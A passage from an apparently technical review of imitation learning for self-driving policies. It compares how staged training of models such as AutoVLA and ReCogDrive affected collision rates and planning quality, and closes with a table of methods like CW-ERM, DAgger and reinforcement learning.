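AutoVLA hit the pedestrian in about 58 scenes before the extra training, 122 after the first stage and 20 after the second. Yet the first stage had more than doubled the share of open-loop tests in which the model's planned path was collision-free. The collision rate alone can also mislead, since LAW hit nobody at first because it barely moved.

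After the first stage, AutoVLA slowed down before the parked vehicle in 58% of open-loop tests, up from 10%. Once the pedestrian appeared, however, it braked harder in only 12% of tests, up from 9%. In the first stage's data, the car had always slowed to the expert's speed by that point. If AutoVLA arrived faster, it would have been in a state that the data did not cover. Covariate shift is therefore a plausible cause of the collisions, but Luo and colleagues did not test whether arriving at the expert's speed would have prevented them.

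The second stage differed from the first in more than its training states. In the first stage, the researchers chose which version of the model to keep based on its open-loop plans, but in the second they used its collision rate while driving. They also did not train a version for equally long on more of the expert's driving for comparison. The model's own states are a likely reason for the improvement, but how much they contributed on their own is unknown.

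ReCogDrive also shows that training on an expert's states can work well. Most of its reduction in collisions came in the first stage. On a test track, a van passed a pedestrian dummy safely in one of five attempts with the base version, four of five after the first stage, and two of five after the second. Five attempts are too few to rank the stages, but the second stage did not clearly help.

One possible explanation is that the simulator in the second stage carried out only the first half-second of each plan, and the rest became less accurate. In open-loop tests in simulation, the share of collision-free plans from ReCogDrive fell from 77% after the first stage to 53% after the second. On the van, the model took about 0.8 seconds to produce a plan, so the later part of each plan may have mattered more.

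AutoVLA's rise to 75% does not mean that CW-ERM would cause more collisions, because neither stage reweighted existing recordings. The first stage added new situations and labels from a program, while CW-ERM repeats human driving in known scenes. But both train only on states that an expert reached and give more weight to situations where the model fails. The result shows that such training can improve a model's plans and still make its driving much worse. Developers using CW-ERM should therefore let the second policy drive before accepting it, even if its loss on the failed scenes has fallen.

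### How many rounds are worth running?

In these experiments, most of the gain came early. For AutoVLA, the share of open-loop tests without a planned collision rose from 26% to 40%, 52%, 54%, 58% and 58% over the five rounds of the first stage. The second stage had two rounds, and the first accounted for nearly all of the reduction in collisions. The Lao Siji project also got most of its gain from two rounds.

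A later round can make the policy worse. Luo and colleagues accepted a new version of ReCogDrive only if it did better on a separate set of development scenes. When they accepted every version, the fourth round lowered the share of tests without a planned collision from 75% to 70%. They also needed to keep ordinary recordings in the training data. Without any, the model's error on ordinary driving rose by 41% after four rounds, compared with 4% when ordinary recordings made up half the data.

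A second round of CW-ERM would need one more simulation pass and training run, but no expert. It is uncertain whether it would help as much, because it would still only add copies of recorded states. If developers have a program that can provide good labels, they could instead spend the same simulation time labelling the states just before each failure, as Zhong and colleagues did.

The table compares the methods with ordinary BC. The costs are in addition to the first training run.

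| Method | Expert needed beyond the recordings? | Simulator needed? | New states added? | Guarantee | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CW-ERM | No | Yes, to find failures | No | No better bound than BC | One simulation pass and a second training run |
| State perturbation | No | No, but camera policies need new images | Yes, close to the recordings | Slower error growth under strict conditions | Little, apart from any rendering |
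| DAgger | Yes, to label the policy's states | Yes, unless the policy drives a real car | Yes, the policy's own | Linear in task length if regret vanishes | Driving, labelling and training in every round |
| Drifted states with the recorded path as target | No | Yes, log replay is enough | Yes, the policy's own | None | Up to three predictions per example in the 2026 experiment |
| Differentiable simulation | No | Yes, with usable gradients | Yes, the policy's own | None | Rollouts throughout training and memory for every step |
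| Reinforcement learning on failed scenes | No, but it needs a reward | Yes, to score plans or let the policy drive | Only if the policy drives during training | None | Several scored attempts per scene |
| Generated scenes | Usually, to provide safe labels | Yes, or another way to generate scenes | Yes, but not necessarily the policy's own | None | Scene generation, labelling and further training |
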